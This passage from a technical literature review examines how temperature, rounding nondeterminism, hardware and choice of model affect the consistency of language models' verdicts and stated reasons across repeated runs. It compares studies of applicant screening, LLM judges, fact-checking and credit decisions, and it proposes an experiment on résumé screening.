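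They pooled the counts across trips, so the results give only indirect evidence of whether the reasons for any one trip changed. Every trial used the same trips, so a variable's total could change only if the model's reasons changed for at least one trip. If the model names a variable for a trip with probability q, and the runs are independent, that trip adds q(1 − q) to the variance of the total. This is zero only if the model always names the variable or never does. The narrower spreads at low temperatures therefore suggest that the reasons for individual trips became steadier too.

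Consistent reasons weren't necessarily informative. Without the fine-tuning and the literature summary, the model named the same two variables for every high-risk trip in most trials, even at temperature 0.5, because its explanations didn't reflect the differences between trips. When asked to predict risk, the model without fine-tuning identified only 2% of the risky trips.

The study's results may not apply to applicant screening. A general model might favor particular reasons less strongly than one fine-tuned for the task, and it would have to reach the verdict itself.

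*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how temperature affects verdicts. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, with top-p and top-k switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Average verdict agreement fell only from 97.7% at temperature 0 to 94.2% at temperature 1. But the share of requests whose label changed at least once rose from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B. A researcher who raises the temperature to find more reasons can therefore expect to set aside more runs because the verdict changed.

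Averages over many cases can hide the effect of temperature. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an LLM judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of its scores for the same response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the average scores tracked the responses' intended levels of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) about equally well at all three temperatures.

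*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examines something closer to stated reasons, since it prompts models to describe a change to a case that would reverse their verdict. Running the experiment at temperature 1 made little difference to the overall results. The explanations for individual cases could still have changed, as long as about the same number succeeded in reversing the verdict.

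### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

Text can vary even at temperature zero because computers round as they add, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

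Thinking Machines argues that outputs change mainly because the batch size varies with how many other people are using the service. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the company argues that this isn't the main cause, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return the same answers.

The company had a large open model, Qwen3-235B, write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", which are both true. When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, that software took 42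 seconds instead of 26.

How often the text changes depends heavily on the model. Larsen found that at temperature zero, all five responses to a request were byte-identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's label changed on only 9.2% of requests, so for roughly three quarters of all requests its text varied while the label stayed the same. Larsen didn't examine whether the varying text gave different reasons.

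The byte-identical responses also revealed labelling errors, because Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them mixed labels for 9 of 154 requests with the Qwen model and 1 of 643 with the Llama model. Researchers who use an LLM judge to code reasons could check for such errors by having it code the same rationale several times.

Hardware and number formats can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs at temperature zero changed with the type and number of processors, and varied more in BF16, a compact number format, than in two more precise formats. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model always produced the same text when the format stayed the same, but the agreement rate between its outputs in BF16 and another 16-bit format was only 41%. An auditor who reruns a company's model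 on different hardware might therefore see different rationales even if she copies every sampling setting.

According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, rounding differences can change the top token when the two highest scores are close. They probably couldn't reverse the degree's lead of 0.5 in the worked example, but they might reverse a lead of 0.01. A near tie earlier in the text could still lead the model to cite short tenure instead.

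### Models with fixed sampling settings

Some operators can't lower the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Other operators would have to switch off the model's reasoning first, as with the GPT-6 models that Ul Haq and colleagues used to screen CVs. Switching it off could also change how the model assesses a CV, so comparing the two modes wouldn't isolate the effect of temperature.

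Some services ignore the temperature setting without returning an error, so nothing alerts the researcher. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models an economics exam and requested a temperature of zero for each. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, accepts a temperature but doesn't use it. Two identical requests to R1 with the temperature set to zero produced the same correct answer with different derivations, and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. In pilot runs, R1 changed its final answer on about one case in five.

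Gateways that forward requests to model providers can also ignore sampling settings without returning an error. OpenAI's reasoning models don't support a custom temperature, but when Akimitsu requested 1.5 for GPT-5.5 through the gateway OpenRouter, the model answered normally and no error appeared. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that the gateway ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's own service rejects them.

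A study that reports temperature zero may therefore have sampled at a model's default setting. The researchers could then mistake ordinary sampling variation for rounding effects, or conclude that the model's reasons are unstable even at its steadiest setting. To avoid this, they would need to check that the temperature setting has an effect for each model and service.

### The missing experiment

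No published study appears to have varied the temperature in an applicant-screening task and categorized the reasons the model cited. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) tested temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for screening research papers, but recorded only whether the model included each paper. It limited answers to eight tokens, too few for a rationale. It also reports using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the temperature may have had no effect.

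*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) comes closer to separating verdicts from reasons, but at only one temperature. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, checked 12 conversations for eight types of misconception, ten times at temperature 1. It flagged all 12 conversations in every run, but the number of misconceptions it flagged, out of 96 possible conversation-type pairs, varied between 17 and 20. The smallest and largest sets could therefore overlap by at most 0.85. However, the model considered each type in a separate request, so it didn't have to choose which reasons to include, as it would in a short rationale.

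A suitable experiment could use a general open model on the researcher's own equipment, with software that gives the same output for every batch size and with top-p and top-k switched off:

1. Choose 20 résumés that each have several true weaknesses, half of them clear rejections and half borderline, and sort them using a separate batch of runs.
2. Run each résumé 30 times at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and once at zero. That makes 1,820 rationales, few enough for people to code.
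3. Keep the prompt and the length limit the same throughout, because longer rationales have room for more reasons.
4. Have coders who don't know the temperature list the reasons in each rationale and check them against the résumé.
5. Compare runs that reached the same verdict, and report the overlap, the number of distinct reasons and the share of false ones at each temperature.

If most of the change is in the wording, lowering the temperature should make the texts much more alike but barely affect how much their reasons overlap. If each answer names some of several real weaknesses, raising the temperature should bring out more of them without adding false ones. A rising share of false reasons would support the more worrying view that the explanations are unreliable even when the verdicts are steady.

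The researcher should also check how often the reasons the model gives at temperature 0 match those it cites most at temperature 1. If they often differ, an audit at temperature 0 could approve explanations that few applicants would receive from a system that samples its answers.

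## How the amount of change differs between models and tasks

At the same temperature, some models give much more consistent answers than others when sampled repeatedly. A single model is also much more consistent on some questions than on others. Few studies measure both differences together, and some of the most useful comparisons between models cover only verdicts.

### Asking what and asking why

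In the clearest comparison, DeepSeek-V3 answered the same 44 questions about a paper on simulating shop staff eight times. Its answers to "why" questions varied more than its answers to "what" questions. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* calls this drop in embedding similarity, about 0.2, the "justification penalty". The researchers also gave the same prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5.1 and a Gemini Flash model, and compared the four models' answers.

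| Type of question | One model, eight runs | Four different models |
|---|---|---|
| Fact (1 question) | 0.921 | 0.959 |
| Description (23) | 0.750 | 0.666 |
| Justification (13) | 0.551 | 0.474 |
| Evaluation (5) | 0.586 | 0.459 |
| All 44, including two yes-or-no questions | 0.664 | 0.586 |

The overall average was 0.08 lower between different models than between runs of one model. The average for justifications was at least 0.19 lower than for descriptions in both columns, so the type of question made more than twice as much difference as the change of model.

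The paper's explanation is that a description is tied to a particular passage, while a justification can draw on several causes. Shergadwala explained the differences between human-resources criteria similarly. However, based on the published averages, the two yes-or-no questions scored just under 0.5, lower than the justifications, so asking for a reason is not the only thing that makes answers vary.

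The two least consistent questions, with averages of 0.355 and 0.423, concerned data that the shop study lacked or hadn't used. The paper suggests that the answers varied because the source was unclear on these points. If the same is true of screening, a model's reasons might vary more when they concern something a résumé omits than something it states. The 44 questions were all about one paper, so they can't show whether this is true of screening, but it would be easy to test.

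The scores also reflect both changes of wording and changes of reason. One question asked how data had affected the design of the simulation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude all answered that small samples had led to the use of triangular distributions. Gemini gave a different reason, saying that the first results hadn't matched the shop's real performance, so the researchers had let staff swap roles. This example compares different models, though, and the paper gives no such examples for DeepSeek's eight runs.

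Reasons can also look steadier when a task offers fewer to choose from. Pawar and colleagues found that different models' reasons overlapped slightly more when the models rated risky prompts (0.729) than when they recommended a financial advisor (0.676). But each prompt had only three or four risk categories, so random picks would overlap by at least 0.625, compared with no more than 0.17 for the client fields in the advisor task. Agreement was therefore far above chance in the advisor task, but possibly no better than chance when the models rated prompts.

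### Isolated outliers in network traffic

Reasons can also be steady on most cases and change sharply on a few. In their network-traffic experiment, Turner and colleagues ran four models 30 times each on 360 flows (records of traffic between computers) from UNSW-NB15, a public security dataset, and collected 43,200 answers. They found that instability often appeared as isolated outlier runs, in which the explanation's embedding was far from the average for the same flow.

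They also found that models with high accuracy on a single pass could still differ meaningfully in how consistent their decisions and explanations were across repeated runs. A security team that chose a model by its single-pass accuracy could miss these differences.

An average can almost completely hide outliers. Suppose that 29 explanations of one flow each have a similarity of 0.95 to the average embedding, and the thirtieth has a similarity of 0.40. The mean is 0.93, the same as for a second flow whose 30 explanations all score 0.93. An analyst who reads only one explanation per flow has a one-in-thirty chance of reading something quite different on the first flow, but will learn roughly the same thing from any run on the second.

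Averaging over flows hides the outlier further. If ten of the 360 flows each had one such explanation, the mean over a model's 10,800 explanations would fall by only 0.0005. Reporting the most distant explanation for each flow, or the share of explanations beyond a set distance, would reveal these cases.

Studies with few runs will usually miss outliers like this. An explanation that appears once in 30 runs on average has a 24% chance of appearing in eight runs. DeepSeek's eight runs showed no outlier, with the average similarity between any two runs staying between 0.631 and 0.700. But a rare change on one question would barely affect these averages, which cover all 44 questions.

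Distance from the average embedding also has weaknesses. An explanation for "attack" will differ from one for "normal traffic", so an outlier may only reflect a different decision. The measure can also miss a large change. If 15 runs cite an unusual port and 15 cite the length of the connection, the average lies midway between the two groups, and no run stands out.

### Judges that label the same text five times

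*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared proprietary and open models as judges of whether a text follows its instructions. The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 requirements in total, and the judge answers yes, partial or no for each requirement. For example, one instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the judge checks the sentence count, the banned letter and the grammar separately.

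Each judge assessed the same texts five times at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of requirements on which at least one of the five labels differed from the others.

| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 6.6% |
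| Qwen3.5-4B (open) | 24.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B (open) | 35.4% | no such mode |

The open models were much less steady, but they were also very small, at three and four billion parameters. Lee and colleagues chose them because they could run on limited hardware, so the experiment can't separate the effect of openness from that of size. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of judges for Korean customer-support conversations, suggests that size matters. It repeated each request three times on six models. GPT-5.4 nano, a small proprietary model, had the lowest agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.74). Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest, at 0.97, and the other four scored at least 0.85.

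MCJudgeBench tested four models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made three of them less steady, increasing Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of changed labels almost fivefold, and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly steadier. All four improved on macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how judges resolve borderline requirements, which corrects some labels and adds variation to others.

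Consistent labels weren't necessarily accurate. The correct answer was yes for 85% of the requirements, so always answering yes would produce labels that never changed and would be more accurate than eight of the 11 configurations in the table.

MCJudgeBench records labels but not rationales, so it can't show which models' reasons change least across repeated samples. Models also differ in how many reasons they give, as V found with blocked requests. If a model lists nearly every available reason, its reasons will overlap heavily between samples even if it has no stable preference among them.

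### Fact-checks drawn as graphs

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) collected both verdicts and explanations from models doing fact-checking, but compared only the verdicts between runs. It used 84 false health claims, each of which cites a real study and misrepresents it. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B judged every claim three times in each of several settings. The table shows how often a model's three verdicts on a claim matched when it had a detailed prompt.

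| Model | With the full study | With selected passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.6% |

GPT-5 was less consistent than Qwen3-32B when given the full study but more consistent when given selected passages. Claude Opus 4.7 never changed its verdict when given the full study, but it labelled only 45% of these false claims as incorrect.

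Ghafoor and colleagues report using a temperature of 0.1 for all three models. But Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's reasoning models restrict sampling settings, so that temperature may have applied only to Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran on their own server. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from different sampling settings.

Comparing the graphs avoids counting paraphrases as changes in the reasons. From each explanation, GPT-5 extracted the passages about the study's design, its findings and the flaw in the claim. It then assigned each flaw one of nine labels, such as "hasty generalization". Each flaw and its supporting passages form a sub-graph, which is roughly one cited reason. Two sub-graphs match if they have the same label and their passages have similar meanings, as scored by three LLM judges.

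For each claim and model, the researchers turned only one explanation into a graph, choosing one that gave the correct verdict, and compared it with a human expert's explanation. The graphs therefore don't show whether the reasons changed between runs, although researchers could apply the same method to all the explanations that gave the same verdict.

The comparison with the experts supports the idea that one verdict can have several valid reasons. Only 10% to 19% of each model's sub-graphs matched the expert's, but the researchers accepted 80% to 87% of all sub-graphs after checking the others for support in the study, relevance and sufficiency. Most of the reasons that the expert hadn't given therefore passed these checks. The checks had some weaknesses, because the three tested models also judged relevance and sufficiency, and the one person who checked the support knew which model had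 written each explanation.

### Loan files and other tables

No published study appears to have run a language model repeatedly on the same loan application and coded the reasons it cited. The closest is *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), which used 32 invented cases from credit, trading, portfolio management and checks for money laundering. Llama 3.2 3B handled each case five times with no temperature set, and average verdict agreement was 91.2%.

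A program then compared the text of the five runs. It ignored wording and order, and counted a case as a match if every run contained the same numbers and mentioned the same possible actions, such as approving or referring an application. Eight of the 32 cases (25%) matched. Three cases matched for Llama 3.1 8B and eight for Claude Sonnet 5. When the program ignored the numbers, 18 cases matched for each of the Llama models.

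Comparing 91.2% with 25% exaggerates the difference between verdicts and reasons, because the verdict figure is an average over runs, while the text figure counts only cases in which all the runs matched. Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts matched across all runs in 19 of the 32 cases, or 59%. If both counts come from the same runs, the text still changed in at least 11 of those 19 cases.

A different number doesn't always mean a different reason. The reason changes if one run cites the applicant's debt and another her income, but not if one writes 0.42 and another writes 42% for the same ratio. The program doesn't check which variable a number describes, what its units are or whether the sentence is negated, so it could also match two rationales that use the same debt ratio to support opposite points.

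In the same study, Claude Opus 5 gave its most common verdict for the case in 959 of 960 runs, with 30 runs per case. In the remaining run, it changed a clear credit approval to a referral and cited one past delinquency. The paper calls this a defensible alternative judgment. An applicant who received that referral would get a reasonable explanation for a decision the model almost never makes.

Other credit studies compare a model's reasons with a reference list instead of with another run, so they don't show whether the model would name the same features again. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compared the four features that a language model named with the four that mattered most to a statistical credit model, on about 500 cases for each pair of models. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4-turbo matched an average of 0.8 features for logistic regression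 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 0.3. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, GPT-4-turbo matched 0.86 and Claude matched 0.93. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared three small models' explanations with SHAP values, for tasks that included predicting loan repayment.

A wrong explanation can still be repeatable. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a small model, Phi-2, turned the main factors behind a credit score into prose, always choosing the most probable token. In one audited case, the model described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the figures in its prompt showed them lowering it. Rerunning it on the same machine would probably produce the same text, and therefore a perfect stability score.

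Using tabular data from outside lending, Hu and colleagues found that their truck-safety language model ranked variables more consistently between trials than a random forest did at temperatures below 0.6. A language model's explanations can therefore be at least as steady as those of older statistical methods, although this model was fine-tuned for its task and the rankings pooled many trips.

In the income-prediction experiment in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, models predicted from a person's age and education whether she earned more than $50,000, then proposed a change that would reverse the prediction. To check that the predictions were steady, the researchers gave 50 rewordings of the prompt to Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 1. The predictions stayed the same except in a narrow band near the boundary between the two answers. This result is only indirectly relevant because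 the test varied the prompt and didn't repeat the explanations.

The same experiment shows that an explanation can depend strongly on the request. The models' suggestions reversed the prediction 97% of the time on average when the researchers asked for any change that would do so, but only 36% of the time when they asked for the smallest such change. A lender that reworded its request for reasons could see a larger change in the reasons than if it reran the same prompt.

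### Why the scores do not form one ranking

The studies differ in almost every respect that affects a stability score.

| Study | Task | Models | Runs | Temperature | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 360 network flows | Four open models | 30 | Not given in the abstract | Distance of each explanation from the average embedding |
| *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* | 44 questions on one paper | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | Not set (chat interface) | Average similarity between pairs of answers |
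| Lee and colleagues | 653 requirements | Five proprietary, two open | 5 | 1 | Share of requirements with any changed label |
| Ghafoor and colleagues | 84 false health claims | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-32B | 3 | 0.1 reported | Share of claims with three matching verdicts |
| *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* | 32 finance cases | Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | Not set | Share of cases with the same numbers and actions in every run |
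| *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* | Income from age and education | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 reworded prompts | 1 | Whether predictions stayed the same |

Different ways of counting can give very different scores for the same answers. GPT-5.2 without reasoning changed at least one of its five labels on 9.5% of the requirements in MCJudgeBench, but only 4.5% of pairs of labels disagreed. In the fact-checking study, GPT-5's three verdicts all matched on 72.6% of claims with the full study. If two of the three matched on all the remaining claims, its average verdict agreement was about 91%.

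A model also looks less consistent with more runs per case if researchers count the cases in which every run gives the same verdict. A model that departs from its usual yes-or-no verdict 5% of the time will give all matching verdicts on 86% of cases with three runs, 77% with five and 21% with thirty.

Similarity to an average embedding is also higher than similarity between pairs of texts. If n embeddings all have length 1 and the average similarity between pairs is s, their average similarity to the mean embedding is:

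√((1 + (n − 1)s) / n)

Eight answers with an average pairwise similarity of 0.664 score 0.84 on this measure, which resembles the one in the network-traffic study. It would make DeepSeek's answers look much steadier, although the texts would not have changed.

Even two pairwise scores may not be comparable, because their usual range depends on the measure and the texts, as with the near-identical rationales in the slur audit. The subject alone can change a score considerably. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, justifications from different models were most alike when the models rated political risk and least alike when they rated how specific a text was.

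Ranking the texts avoids some of these problems. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* took a comment from one run, ranked all the comments from another run by their similarity to it, and checked whether comments on the same item ranked near the top. Only the order counts, so a measure that gives every pair a high score has no advantage. Word frequencies and three embedding models all gave nearly the same ordering of model pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.98. But matching comments is easier when the items cover very different topics, so these scores, too, are comparable only between models that commented on the same items.
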